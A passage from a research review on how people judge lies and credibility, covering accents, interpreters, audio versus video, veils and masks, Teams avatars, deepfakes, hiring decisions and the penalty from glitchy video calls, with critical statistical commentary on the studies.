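Two later attempts to replicate Lev-Ari and Keysar's finding failed. A related study by Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari (2021) found that British listeners believed statements less when they were spoken in a Polish accent, and that hearing Polish-accented speech beforehand changed this effect. *Effects of exposure and explicit stereotypes on veracity judgments of Polish-accented English* (2024) reports a close, preregistered replication in which neither the accent nor earlier exposure to it affected how well listeners understood the statements or whether they believed them.

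These listeners understood the Polish speakers as well as the British ones, so the replication is stronger evidence against an effect of sounding foreign than against an effect of being hard to understand. Listeners might still be less likely to believe a speaker they can barely understand. A failure to replicate the trivia effect also does not undermine the finding that observers more often judge second-language speakers to be lying, because someone reciting trivia has no story to remember, no reason to be nervous and no details to leave out.

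Accents can matter even between native speakers. Courthouse News' *How accents sway the scales of justice* (2025) reports research in which accents seen as lower in status were more likely to influence judgments of guilt and credibility. Status is a separate explanation from listening effort, because people can look down on an accent they understand easily. But listeners can also miss information when speech is unfamiliar. *The impact of British accents on perceptions of eyewitness statements* describes how even court transcribers in Philadelphia wrongly recorded African-American Vernacular English.

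### Interpreters

An interpreter lets speakers use their first language and lets the observer hear a fluent voice. This should remove much of the disbelief if accents cause it. But if the cause is thin or simply worded answers, as Volz's written statements suggest it sometimes is, an interpreter will help only if the translation is fuller than the speaker's own answer in the second language would have been.

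Akehurst and colleagues review experiments by Ewens and colleagues on how interpreters affect signs of lying. In one, people gave less detail through an interpreter than without one, and signs of lying were less common. In another, the amount of detail distinguished truth tellers from liars whether or not an interpreter was present. When people were asked to tell their stories in reverse order, two signs of lying appeared in interpreted accounts and none in accounts given in a second language.

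These experiments measured speakers' accounts but not observers' verdicts. Akehurst and colleagues noted in 2018 that researchers had yet to test how interpreters affect lie detection and bias. An obvious next experiment would have the same people lie and tell the truth both in a second language and through an interpreter, with observers rating their own confidence after each verdict. A fluent translation might well make observers more confident while hiding the hesitations and word choices they would otherwise have used to judge the speaker.

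### Whether confidence changes too

The little evidence on confidence suggests that it is more closely related to whether observers believe a speaker than to how well they detect lies. Da Silva and Leach's observers were more confident about honest native speakers than about honest second-language speakers. Another abstract of the study, also titled *Detecting deception in second-language speakers*, adds that they judged honest native speakers most accurately. The truth bias towards native speakers could explain at least part of both findings, because it would raise accuracy on native speakers' true statements whatever the observers' skill, and people are generally surer when they judge a statement to be true.

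Solodukhin also measured confidence, and her observers were more confident when judging liars than truth tellers, the opposite of the pattern in the 1997 meta-analysis. She does not highlight a difference in confidence between levels of English. Evans, Pimentel and colleagues describe their observers as "more certain" that the weakest speakers of English were lying when those speakers were in fact lying. But their rating scale combined the verdict with how sure the observer was, so a higher average could mean that observers felt surer or that more of them leaned towards "lie".

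Volz found that readers' confidence in a judgment was unrelated to whether it was correct. Low confidence in a judgment therefore would not have helped identify the honest non-native writers whom readers had wrongly disbelieved.

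## Judging people through avatars, filters, face coverings and sound alone

Once a lie has been recorded, researchers can mute the recording, change its background or replace the speaker with an avatar, so observers can judge the same lie in several forms. This is impossible with a second language, because speaking one changes how the speaker behaves. In most experiments, hiding the speaker's face had little effect on accuracy, while removing the sound lowered it. Few researchers measured confidence, but those who did found that it can fall while accuracy stays the same.

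### Sound without a picture

Bond and DePaulo found 50 studies in which experimenters varied what observers could see and hear. Observers were least accurate with silent video. Across the whole literature, accuracy averaged 50.5% for silent video, 53.0% for sound alone and 54.0% for video with sound. Observers were also more accurate with written transcripts than with silent video, and accuracy did not differ significantly among transcripts, sound alone and video with sound.

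Observers' small advantage over guessing therefore comes almost entirely from what speakers say and how they sound. In comparisons between different studies, adding video to sound improved accuracy by about one percentage point at most. When the same researchers tested both formats, the improvement was only 0.06 standard deviations, which was not significantly different from zero.

The picture has a clearer effect on whether observers believe a speaker. They judged 52% of statements true from silent video, 56% from video with sound, and 59% from sound alone. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people imagine a liar as visibly tormented, and that an honest person can look tormented for other reasons. In silent video, observers believed 54% of speakers who had no motive to be believed but only 47% of those who had one. The motive made no difference to whether speakers sounded honest. These figures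 also compare different studies, but they suggest that an honest person who badly wants to be believed may do better on the telephone.

Seeing the speaker does not seem to help more when the stakes are high. In *Video killed the radio star?*, Evanoff, Porter and Black (2014) gave 231 students 20 televised appeals for a missing relative, half of them by people who had murdered that relative, as full video, silent video, sound or transcripts. Average accuracy ranged from 51.2% with full video to 54.1% with transcripts, a difference that could easily be chance. Students who read the transcripts called about 59% of the appeals honest, compared with about half in the other groups. As a result, they judged more of the honest appeals correctly (63%) and fewer of the murderers' appeals (45%).

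Bond and DePaulo had found that observers tended instead to believe transcripts less often than full video, though they had only five comparisons. There is no good basis yet for predicting whether written statements will make people more or less trusting.

Giorgianni et al. (2025) reported a far larger benefit from listening alone. Participants played interviewers who had to remember what a mock suspect said, think of follow-up questions and judge whether the suspect was lying. According to the University of Portsmouth's *Listen closely* (2025), 120 people took part. Those who only heard the suspect were right 61.7% of the time, compared with 35% for those who also saw the suspect. The researchers think that watching and listening at once overloaded the interviewers.

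The percentages match 37 and 21 correct verdicts out of 60, so each person probably gave only one verdict. If so, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 9 to 44 percentage points. Overload could explain a fall to 50%, but not easily a fall to 35%. Something in the picture must have misled people, perhaps because a few suspects looked honest when lying or dishonest when telling the truth.

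Other evidence suggests that seeing the speaker does not usually mislead observers this badly. Bogaard and colleagues found that it made little difference, though they had expected full video to give the worst results. With roughly 650 judgments in each format, their data are hard to reconcile with a gap of more than about eight points. *Does Biasing Nonverbal Information Deteriorate* reports three small studies in which some observers were told to judge only by how detailed a statement was. Seeing the speaker did not in itself make these observers less accurate.

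### Veils and masks

Judges in the United States, Britain and Canada have ruled that witnesses may not testify in a niqab, a veil that covers the face, partly because they believed that detecting lies requires seeing a face. Leach, Ammar and colleagues (2016) tested that belief in *Less is more?* by randomly assigning women to lie or tell the truth while wearing a niqab, a hijab (which covers the head but not the face) or no veil. The 232 Canadian observers were more accurate with women in either kind of veil than with unveiled women. They could not tell the unveiled women's lies from truths. A second study with 291 observers in three countries partly repeated the result.

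This is useful evidence against the judges' assumption, but weaker evidence that veils help. A hijab leaves the face visible, so observers can't have done better with it because misleading facial expressions were hidden. A different group of women also wore each kind of dress, and the unveiled women may have been harder to judge whatever they wore.

Another report, *Detecting lies in veiled witnesses*, studied 60 women and 90 observers and found no significant effect of veiling on the observers' accuracy or bias. Observers relied more on verbal cues when the woman wore a niqab. Only about 20 women wore each kind of dress, and half of them were lying if the groups were balanced, so a few unusual speakers could have produced or hidden an effect.

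Results for face masks are similar. Cash and Pazos (2023) found that masks generally did not impair lie detection, although participants expected them to. Observers did judge negative statements more accurately without a mask. In *People lie less when they put on a medical face mask* (2023), participants were slightly better at recognising truths when masks were worn, by 0.21 standard deviations.

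The gap between how well people expect to judge and how well they do is clearest for smiles. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Face masks facilitate discrimination of genuine and fake smiles*, asked 148 Americans to imagine judging whether 20 smiles were genuine or fake and to predict their performance on a scale from 1 to 9. They expected to do 4.3 points worse if a mask hid the mouth and 2.9 points worse if sunglasses hid the eyes. When other Americans judged the smiles, accuracy was about 69% with the whole face visible, 63% with sunglasses and 79% with a mask. Chinese participants showed the same pattern.

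A genuine smile creases the skin around the eyes, and a mask leaves those creases visible while hiding the mouth movement that anyone can fake. No part of the face is known to reveal a lie so reliably, so there is little reason to expect masks to improve lie detection as much. The experiment does show that people can be badly wrong about which parts of a face they need to see. Grenville and Dwyer (2022), in *Face masks have emotion-dependent dissociable effects on accuracy and confidence*, tested other expressions by showing 100 students masked and unmasked faces. They found that masks affected confidence and accuracy differently, depending on the emotion.

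### Avatars in uniform and mixed settings

Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch (2026), in *Through the Looking-Glass*, tested lie detection with software that many people already use at work. They showed 2,000 American adults six clips each, about 40 seconds long, in which a speaker said something positive about a person in their life. Half of the statements were lies. The researchers took the clips from an existing collection of 80 speakers, each of whom made one true and one false statement, and placed every clip inside a Microsoft Teams call window.

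The researchers prepared three versions of each clip. The first was the original recording. The second smoothed the speaker's skin, adjusted the lighting and added a virtual background. The third replaced the speaker with a Teams avatar. The researchers designed 80 avatars by hand to resemble the speakers.

In the uniform setting (Study 1), each observer saw all six clips in the same version. In the mixed setting (Study 2), each observer saw two originals, two retouched clips and two avatars in random order. After every clip, observers said whether the speaker was lying, how confident they were and how trustworthy the speaker seemed. The researchers converted the five-point ratings to a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 1 ("extremely").

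| Setting | Version | Accuracy | "True" verdicts | Confidence | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Original | 52.3% | 59.9% | 0.564 | 0.510 |
| Uniform | Retouched | 51.1% | 58.1% | 0.570 | 0.504 |
| Uniform | Avatar | 54.1% | 61.5% | 0.552 | 0.485 |
| Mixed | Original | 54.1% | 59.7% | 0.575 | 0.499 |
| Mixed | Retouched | 52.2% | 57.6% | 0.556 | 0.477 |
| Mixed | Avatar | 53.4% | 57.7% | 0.529 | 0.419 |

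Neither retouching nor avatars significantly changed overall accuracy or the share of "true" verdicts in either setting. In the mixed setting, retouching and avatars both lowered confidence and trust. In the uniform setting, avatars slightly lowered trust, but the other effects on confidence and trust were not significant.

A confidence rating of 0.529 is just above the scale point for "moderately confident". It does not mean that observers felt 53% sure, so the ratings cannot show whether observers were overconfident.

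Confidence fell modestly, from 0.575 to 0.529, or about 0.18 standard deviations. This is equivalent to fewer than one in five ratings moving down by a single step. Trust in avatars fell by about 0.30 standard deviations, equivalent to one in three ratings moving down a step.

Observers tend to be more confident when they judge a statement true, but that cannot explain why they were less confident about avatars. In the mixed setting, the share of "true" verdicts was only two percentage points lower for avatars than for originals. Even if people were ten points more confident in "true" verdicts on a 100-point scale, this difference would have lowered their average confidence by 0.2 points, not the 4.6 points observed.

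As an incentive, observers who judged at least five of the six clips correctly earned a $2 bonus, which doubled their pay. The bonus went to 289 people, but luck alone would have produced between 270 and 280 winners if all observers had the same accuracy of about 53%. The number of winners therefore gives no sign of a group who were especially good at detecting lies despite the avatars.

### How much accuracy could have changed

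Navajas Fernández and colleagues could usually have detected a change in accuracy of three to five percentage points, but not a change of one or two points. Observers who saw the original clips were only two to four points better than guessing, so a drop too small to detect could still have halved that advantage.

Combining the two settings narrows the range. By a rough calculation, accuracy was 0.4 points higher with avatars than with the originals, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.7 points lower to 2.6 points higher. Losing all ability to tell lies from truths would have lowered accuracy by about three points, which is outside that range. The comparison is also fairer than that between veiled and unveiled women, because the same 80 speakers appeared in every version.

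Accuracy was stable, except that observers in the uniform setting recognised truths about three percentage points more often when they saw avatars. This was one of eight such comparisons (truths and lies, two altered versions, two settings), and the difference did not recur in the mixed setting, so it may well be due to chance.

Navajas Fernández and colleagues treat the stable accuracy as evidence against cue theories, because an avatar hides most of the behaviour that is supposed to give away a lie. The result does suggest that faces reveal little in ordinary video calls about harmless subjects. But these speakers had little reason to feel guilty or afraid, so they may have shown few signs of lying even without an avatar. A fairer test would put avatars on speakers like Sweeney and Ceci's volunteers, whom observers judged much more accurately, because accuracy would have more room to fall.

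The researchers planned to recruit 1,000 people but doubled the sample after seeing the first 1,000 sets of answers, because the differences in accuracy were smaller than they had expected. They see no risk of false positives, since accuracy did not change even in the larger sample. However, they also used the extra answers to test trust and confidence, and adding data after one look at the results can raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 8%.

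That hardly matters for the lower confidence in judging avatars in the mixed setting, which is far too clear to be an accident of this kind. It matters more for the claim that avatars lower confidence more in a mixed setting than in a uniform one, because the p-value for that comparison was .026. A second experiment with a fixed sample size would make that claim more convincing.

These averages do not show whether observers were more accurate when they were more confident. The statistical models in the paper and its appendix analyse accuracy and confidence separately, without testing whether one predicts the other. The researchers also asked observers how many of the six clips they thought they had judged correctly, but do not report the answers.

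Their data could help settle the dispute that Smith and Leach began. The two studies contain 12,042 judgments. At 53% accuracy, about 3,800 judgments would give an 80% chance of detecting the strongest link between confidence and accuracy that signal detection theory allows. The full set would give about a 70% chance of detecting a link half as strong. Comparing the three versions would be harder, but it could show whether avatars make confidence a worse guide to accuracy or only make people less confident.

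### From watching to listening

After the last clip, observers chose up to three cues that had most influenced their verdict. They chose similar cues for retouched and original clips, but considerably different ones for avatars.

| Cue | Original | Avatar |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze and eye contact | 42.1% | 17.2% |
| Facial expressions | 30.0% | 13.9% |
| Body language | 29.5% | 11.2% |
| Tone and pitch of voice | 20.1% | 41.6% |
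| Fluency of speech | 33.3% | 51.6% |
| How specific the story was | 29.8% | 37.3% |
| How consistent the story was | 15.9% | 29.1% |

The table may overstate how much more closely observers listened to the avatars. They chose about two of these seven cues on average for each version, so the gains for voice and content almost exactly match the losses for gaze, face and body. Someone who always judges mainly by the story might name eye contact after watching a real person, have no reason to name it after watching an avatar, and still base their verdict on the same evidence both times.

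Hartwig and Bond's results suggest that observers may also have relied on gaze less than they said. If so, hiding it would change their verdicts little. It could still make them less confident, because they would lack a cue they believed they needed, as people did when they imagined judging a smile behind a mask.

If observers paid more attention to content, their accuracy should have improved, according to Levine's truth-default theory. Navajas Fernández and colleagues suggest that it did not improve because observers had nothing to check the stories against. A stranger's claim to admire a friend is hard to contradict, but an interviewer with a candidate's employment record might notice a date that does not match.

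### Why avatars mattered more next to ordinary faces

In the uniform setting, avatars lowered confidence by only 0.012, which was not significant. This result fits Expectancy Violations Theory better than the fluency account, under which avatars should lower confidence whether or not other speakers use them.

The result does not rule out processing fluency as an explanation. The 95% confidence interval for the uniform setting includes a fall of up to 0.04, almost the size of the fall in the mixed setting. Navajas Fernández and colleagues proposed fluency only after seeing the results, and never asked observers how easy the clips were to follow. Some observers described the avatars as "hard to read", but a few comments cannot show that difficulty caused the loss of confidence.

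The preregistered hypotheses do not help to choose between the theories either. The researchers predicted that altered video would affect trust, accuracy and confidence, without saying in which direction, and that the effects would be stronger in a mixed setting. Either a rise or a fall in confidence would have confirmed their hypotheses.

Contrast may instead have changed how observers used the scale without changing how confident they felt. Observers who see only avatars have nothing to compare them with and may call a typical one "moderately" easy to judge, while those who have just seen a real face can give an avatar a lower rating to mark the difference. Confidence in the original clips was slightly higher in the mixed setting than in the uniform one (0.575 against 0.564), but the difference was not significant. Participants who saw all three versions may also have guessed what the experiment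 was about.

The existing data allow a simple check. The clips came in random order, so about a third of the roughly 1,040 observers in the mixed setting saw an avatar first and had nothing to contrast it with. If contrast is responsible, their confidence on that first clip should be about as high as that of observers who saw an original first.

The trust ratings are harder to explain by how observers used the scale. Observers trusted avatars less in the mixed setting (0.419) than in the uniform one (0.485), but their trust in the original speakers was no higher in the mixed setting. Jakesch, Hancock and three colleagues had found something similar in 2019 with written online profiles. When readers believed that people had written some profiles and AI had written others, they distrusted the owners of profiles they suspected were AI-written. The researchers called this the Replicant Effect.

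On this account, when some speakers use avatars and others show themselves, people distrust the avatar users because they seem to be hiding. One participant in the 2026 experiment called them "social snipers" who use anonymity to avoid responsibility. But the researchers added the avatars later, so none of the speakers had chosen one. In a real meeting, using an avatar is usually a choice, so colleagues might judge it more harshly, or less harshly if they know of a good reason.

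The researchers collected their data in August 2025, when retouching and virtual backgrounds were common but avatars were not. If surprise causes the loss of trust, the loss should fade as people get used to avatars. If the loss comes from comparing people who show their faces with people who don't, it could last as long as some people in a meeting keep their cameras on.

### Trusting a person and believing a statement

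Observers in the mixed setting trusted avatars less but believed them almost as often as anyone else. Navajas Fernández and colleagues explain this with the philosopher Richard Holton's distinction between trust, which is an attitude towards a person and involves feelings about them, and belief, which concerns whether a particular statement is true. For example, someone can believe a stranger's directions to the station but not trust the stranger with a suitcase.

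A more ordinary explanation is that the trust scale was more sensitive. Observers can express slight unease on a five-step scale, but when they have to choose between "lie" and "truth", it changes their verdict only if the decision was already close. Across thousands of judgments, however, many decisions would be close. If verdicts depended entirely on the same impression as trust, the fall in trust of 0.30 standard deviations would have cut the share of "truth" verdicts from 59.7% to about 48%, or to about 54% if half of the fall had carried over.

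The actual share was 57.7%, and the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of one. A fall to 54% is therefore unlikely, though not by a wide margin. Observers seem to have treated "Is this person trustworthy?" and "Is this statement true?" as different questions.

Levine's truth-default theory could explain why belief stayed stable if viewers find an avatar strange but don't take it as evidence of lying. But the researchers asked about lying after every clip, so this experiment cannot test the theory any better than earlier ones did.

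The distinction between believing a statement and trusting the speaker matters when someone has to act on more than that one statement. A manager may accept an avatar user's account of a missed deadline and still be less willing to work with that person again. A study that recorded only verdicts of "lie" or "truth" would not capture that reluctance.

### Synthetic faces that look real

Unlike Teams avatars, which are openly artificial, deepfakes can pass for real recordings. They are videos in which software has generated a realistic face or voice, and they lower credibility in a different way from avatars. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of altered video in three online experiments, using a lecture about viruses by an unknown presenter. Each person saw only one version and rated how credible the message was from 1 to 7 and how easy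 it was to process from 0 to 100.

In the first experiment, with 333 people, the researchers laid a faint, shifting copy of the picture over the original. Ease of processing fell from 86.7 to 57.2 and credibility from 6.2 to 5.8. The fluency account predicts this, since the distortion was unrelated to the content.

The third experiment, with 365 people, replaced the presenter's face, voice or both with synthetic versions. Credibility fell from 6.18 for the real recording to 5.64 when both were synthetic, a drop of about half a standard deviation. A synthetic face or voice alone made no significant difference. Ease of processing did not change with any version, so it cannot readily explain why people found the fully synthetic lecture less credible.

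Suspicion is a more plausible explanation. When both face and voice were synthetic, 54% of viewers thought someone had digitally altered the video, compared with 14% of those who saw the real recording. Viewers who suspected an alteration also gave lower credibility ratings (a correlation of −.40). It is unclear which caused the other, because viewers who find a lecture unconvincing may start to look for signs of fakery.

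The measure of ease was also crude. It was a single slider that people tended to push towards one end or the other, so it could have missed a small difference. The synthetic versions were made with the technology of 2023. In the second experiment, a mild echo did not lower credibility either, unlike the poor sound in Newman and Schwarz's experiments, perhaps because the speech was still fairly easy to follow.

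Wegmann and colleagues' results mean that a drop in an avatar's trustworthiness or credibility is not in itself evidence that people find it difficult to process. Researchers would have to measure difficulty directly, ideally by timing responses as well as asking participants. The results also show that an altered face can lose credibility without a real one beside it. By contrast, avatars had only a small effect in the uniform setting, possibly because an obvious avatar does not make people suspect that someone is trying to pass off a fake as real. But nobody in Wegmann and colleagues' experiments judged whether the presenter was lying, so the comparison is indirect.

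Deciding whether a video is fake is a different task from deciding whether a speaker is lying, and it gives people more evidence. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), 110 people judged videos from two collections and were right 66% of the time on the first and 64% on the second. Their average confidence was about 77% for both, so they were overconfident by 12 or 13 percentage points. More confident people were more accurate on the first collection (a correlation of .36) but not significantly so on the second (.09).

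An observer who spots a synthetic face learns little about the speaker's honesty unless liars are more likely than truth tellers to use one. In Navajas Fernández and colleagues' experiment, liars were no more likely to use one, because the researchers gave avatars to both groups.

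## How low confidence changes a hiring decision

An interviewer who is unsure whether a candidate is lying still has to decide whether to hire them. The doubt is useful if it prompts the interviewer to call a former employer, but it does harm if it leads them to prefer another candidate because that person's video was clearer. How much this matters depends on how accurately the interviewer can tell whether someone is lying.

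### What a "lie" verdict is worth

The observers in Bond and DePaulo's compilation said "lie" to 47% of lies and 39% of truths. They were therefore about 1.2 times as likely (.47/.39) to say "lie" about a false statement as about a true one, and a "lie" verdict multiplies the odds of a lie by that number:

odds after a "lie" verdict = odds before × 1.2

Suppose an employer believes that 20% of applicants invent part of their work history. The odds that a particular applicant did so are 20 to 80, or .25. A "lie" verdict raises the odds to .30, a probability of 23%. A "true" verdict multiplies the original odds by .87 (.53/.61), which lowers the probability to 18%.

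Eight interviewers, each judging independently, would all have to say "lie" before the probability that the applicant was lying passed 50%. Members of a panel react to the same nervous manner, so eight matching verdicts from them would be weaker evidence than eight independent ones.

### When to reject a candidate

Let p be the probability that a candidate is lying, H the cost of hiring a liar and R the cost of rejecting an honest candidate. Rejection is the cheaper choice when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × R, which means when

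p > R / (R + H)

The table applies this threshold to a candidate who starts with a 20% probability of lying.

| Cost of hiring a liar, compared with rejecting an honest candidate | Reject above | Best decision |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | Hire, whatever the verdict |
| 3 times | 25% | Hire, whatever the verdict |
| 4 times | 20% | Hire after "true", reject after "lie" |
| 5 times | 17% | Reject, whatever the verdict |

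The interviewer's verdict affects the best decision only if hiring a liar costs between about 3.3 and 4.6 times as much as rejecting an honest candidate. *To Fake or Not to Fake* cites a 2008 estimate that a bad hire costs 1.4 times the employee's annual salary. If rejecting an honest candidate costs 0.4 of a salary (an invented figure), rejection is the less costly choice when the chance that the candidate is lying exceeds 22%, and the best decision depends on the verdict. But following the verdicts would save the employer less than two days' pay per candidate compared with hiring everyone. A phone call that revealed the truth would save more than 14 weeks' pay, minus the cost of the call.

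This example treats every liar as a bad hire, which may be too harsh. Only some models of faking predict that it makes interviews worse at selecting people, and others suggest it could sometimes improve selection (Buehl, Melchers and colleagues, 2018). If half of the liars turned out to be good employees, the average cost of hiring one would fall to 0.7 of a salary and the threshold for rejection would rise to 36%. A "lie" verdict would then not justify rejecting a candidate who started with a 20% chance of lying.

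### Whether lower confidence is a harm or a correction

People tend to think they are better at detecting lies than they are. Fernandes, Jonauskaite and colleagues (2023), in *Individual differences in self-reported lie detection abilities*, call it a paradox that people as a group perform at guessing level but report being able to detect lies. Making them less sure might therefore do some good.

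Suppose observers are right 54% of the time and feel 70% sure of every verdict. An unfamiliar video format then lowers their confidence to 65% (the confidence figures are invented). Their calibration improves because 65% is closer to 54%, but their resolution doesn't, because they still feel equally sure of every verdict.

An improvement of this size may not change any decisions. An interviewer who treats their confidence that a candidate is lying as the probability will reject the candidate at every threshold in the table, whether they feel 70% or 65% sure. Their confidence would have to fall much further, toward the 23% that the verdict justified, before they acted differently.

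The argument against welcoming this doubt is that it may hurt the candidate who prompted it. Imagine two equally qualified, honest candidates. The interviewer believes both, but feels 70% sure about the one on an ordinary camera and 65% sure about the one using an avatar. If the interviewer uses that feeling to break the tie, the avatar user loses the job every time. A five-point drop for both candidates would not affect the choice. So it matters that avatars produced a clear drop in confidence only when observers also saw ordinary faces. The employer may also lose a candidate to another offer while hesitating.

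### What people do when they feel unsure

Experiments on lie detection usually end once participants have judged whether someone is lying, so most of the evidence on how people act on their doubts comes from other tasks. The closest is a news experiment reported in *Metacognition biases information seeking in assessing ambiguous news* (Guigon, Villeval and Dreher, 2024). Each of 258 students in France read 48 brief news items, some true and some false, on subjects such as ecology and social justice. The students judged whether each item was true, reported their confidence, and chose whether to receive a fact-checking article about it afterwards. They also said how much they would pay to get their choice.

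The results look much like those of a lie-detection experiment. The students were right 51.6% of the time, with 64% accuracy on true items and 39% on false ones. Their confidence explained about 0.1% of the variation in whether they were right, but it was the main influence on whether they asked for the article. The odds that they asked were 6.4 times as high at the lowest level of confidence as at the highest when they judged an item false, and 2.6 times as high when they judged it true.

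If interviewers behave the same way, those who feel sure that a candidate is lying will be especially reluctant to check. The comparison is loose, because the false news items came from people who did not mean to deceive anyone, and the article came too late to change a verdict.

Studies of other tasks also find that people look for less information when they feel sure:

- In *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making*, participants judged colours and could choose to see them again. They did so more often when confidence was low, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy and speed.
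- In *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, participants with a little knowledge asked for more information before diagnosing a disease less often than participants with none, by 15 percentage points.
- *Thinking without knowing* describes consumer research in which people who thought they knew more were less likely to use a website about home-buying and mortgages.

Even inaccurate doubt is useful if it leads an interviewer to check more. At 54% accuracy, nearly every judgment is worth checking, so more checks will catch more liars. But if confidence is unrelated to accuracy, an interviewer who checks only the half of candidates they feel least sure about will miss about half the lies. *Information search under uncertainty across transdiagnostic psychopathology and healthy ageing* raises the opposite risk, that people who are too unsure search more than they need to, though it notes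 there is little direct evidence about this.

An unsure interviewer might instead ask a colleague. The students in Guigon and colleagues' experiment could neither do this nor postpone their verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would do either. If the colleague independently agrees that the candidate is lying, the probability of a lie rises from 23% to 27%. If the colleague disagrees, it falls back to about 21%, almost where it started. Waiting improves accuracy only if someone uses the time to find out more.

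Only one of these lines of research used deception judgments. Reinhard, Volz and colleagues (2023), in *Is the uncertain self good at detecting lies?*, ran five experiments in which 1,309 observers made 19,634 judgments of 464 messages. The researchers reminded some observers of uncertainties about themselves, expecting this to make them care more about whether others were truthful and so pay more attention to the verbal cues that are somewhat useful.

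Across the five experiments, the reminder had a small, non-significant effect on accuracy, which was larger in the laboratory than online. If half of the judgments came from observers who had received the reminder, the experiments had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a gain of two percentage points, so a large benefit is unlikely. The experiments don't show what happens when an interviewer doubts a particular judgment, because someone can feel uncertain about their own life and still be sure that a candidate is lying.

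### How well interviewers detect faking

Most applicants who deceive an interviewer embellish the facts rather than invent a whole career. Psychologists call attempts to control the impression one makes *impression management*. It can be honest, as when an applicant stresses a real strength, or deceptive, which is also called faking.

Experience seems to do little to help interviewers spot lies. *Experienced job interviewers are no better than novices at spotting lying candidates* (Jarrett, 2013) describes an experiment by Reinhard, Scharmach and Müller. Fourteen volunteers each described a job they had held and one they had not. The observers were 46 people who had conducted between 21 and 1,000 interviews, 92 with less experience and 214 students with none. Overall accuracy was 52%, and the experienced interviewers did no better than the novices, but experience had made them more suspicious,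 and they said "lie" more often.

*Honest And Deceptive Impression Management In The Employment Interview* reports five experiments in which 246 professional and 270 novice interviewers tried to identify applicants' tactics while watching a video. They often failed, and were worse at spotting deceptive tactics than honest ones. Experience again made no difference. Still, the ratings they gave were related to the tactics they believed an applicant was using. An interviewer who marks down suspected fakers may therefore mark down applicants who aren't faking.

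In a smaller experiment, however, recruiters were better than students at telling true accounts from fictitious ones. Schmid Mast, Bangerter and colleagues, in *How Accurate are Recruiters’ First Impressions of Applicants in Employment Interviews?*, showed 51 recruiters and 80 students four applicants, each of whom gave one true and one fictitious account of themselves. The recruiters picked the true account 64% of the time and the students 47%. Recruiters with more years of experience tended to do better (a correlation of .26).

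Choosing between two accounts from the same person is easier than judging one account alone. By signal detection theory, 64% accuracy on pairs corresponds to about 60% on single statements. That would still be well above average, but the figure comes from only four applicants. The recruiters also received the video by post and worked alone, while the students took part in groups, so the recruiters could have watched the clips more carefully or more than once. The larger studies are a better guide to how much experience helps.

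Schmid Mast and colleagues also found that people who rated themselves as good at reading others were somewhat better at picking the true accounts (a correlation of .25). Part of this correlation arose because recruiters rated themselves higher than students did and also performed better. Within each group the correlation was about .20, which was not statistically significant with so few people. The questionnaire asked about general skill, so even a reliable correlation would not show that interviewers know which of their judgments to trust.

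Research in real interviews gives less reason to rely on interviewers' confidence. Roulin, Bangerter and Levashina (2014) warn in *Interviewers' perceptions of impression management in employment interviews* that interviewers may wrongly believe they can see through applicants. Roulin told UM Today that professionals who think they can spot a lie usually explain it with answers such as "I just know". He later looked for traits that make some people better at detecting impression management. *Individual Differences Predicting Impression Management Detection in Job Interviews* (Roulin, 2016) reports that, among 250 people, neither cognitive ability nor a trusting nature predicted detection on its own, though trusting people did better if they also had high cognitive ability.

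An interviewer's suspicion may depend more on the interviewer than on the applicant. Wingate (2017), in *Liar at First Sight?*, tested 247 students as interviewers and found that those who were more manipulative or scored lower on honesty and humility perceived more faking. The applicants' efforts to impress them had no effect on their judgments.

Roth, Klehe and Willhardt (2021), in *Liar, Liar, Pants on Fire*, coded recordings of interviews and found that deceptive tactics raised interviewers' ratings directly but also lowered them indirectly by making answers less plausible. Interviewers could mark down an implausible answer without deciding that the applicant was lying, and an honest applicant with an unusual story would be marked down too.

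### What a frozen picture does to a candidate

An applicant can lose a job because of a glitch in a video call, even if nobody suspects a lie. Brucks, Rifkin and Johnson (2025), in *Video call glitches trigger uncanniness and harm consequential life outcomes*, combined five main experiments, three supplementary ones and two sets of records from real video calls. According to Columbia Business School, the experiments used freezes of less than a second during natural pauses, so viewers missed nothing the speaker said.

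Nature Asia's *Glitchy video calls break down more than just conversation* (2025) reports that more than 3,000 people watched recorded job interviews, and those who saw glitches were less likely to recommend hiring the candidate. It also reports an experiment on online medical advice with 497 people, in which 77% said they were confident about working with the health professional after a smooth call, compared with 61% after a glitchy one. Glitches also made people less willing to work with a financial adviser and, as WQCS (2025) reports, less likely to believe a sales pitch.

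Records from real calls show the same pattern. In 1,645 conversations, people who experienced glitches liked their partners less and felt less heard. In 472 online parole hearings, boards granted parole in 60% of the hearings without glitches and 48% of those with them.

The parole figures are the most alarming and the hardest to interpret. The researchers found glitches by searching the transcripts for words that people use when a call goes wrong. People have more chances to mention a problem in a long hearing, and a hearing's length might also be related to its outcome. Columbia Business School describes the glitches as essentially random because all the participants used the same institutional internet, but that does not remove the effect of length. The estimate of the gap is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that would run from about 3 to 21 percentage points even if the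 hearings had divided equally between the two groups. The experiments are better evidence that glitches themselves do harm, because the researchers decided who saw them.

Brucks and colleagues attribute the harm to "uncanniness", an eerie feeling that arises when a face or voice suddenly stops behaving like a real one. They sorted glitches into ten types and had people rate how uncanny each one felt. The more uncanny types hurt hiring evaluations more. Some freezes of under a second felt stranger than freezes of several seconds, which would be surprising if people were reacting only to the interruption.

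Glitches had no negative effect when viewers were looking at slides or a shared screen. This is evidence against processing fluency as the main explanation, since a freeze interrupts a slide presentation too. It fits Expectancy Violations Theory better, because people expect faces, but not slides, to move smoothly.

Viewers in the experiments rated their confidence in the health professional and were not asked to judge whether anyone was lying. The results therefore show a penalty for the speaker, but not whether viewers felt less sure of their own judgment. That difference hardly matters to a job candidate. An employer who measured only whether interviewers thought candidates were lying would miss the penalty.

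Employers may also be slow to correct for this effect because they do not believe in it. Businesspeople Johnson interviewed insisted that brief disruptions did not matter, according to Michigan Public. Poorer applicants are likely to suffer most, since they tend to have worse internet connections.

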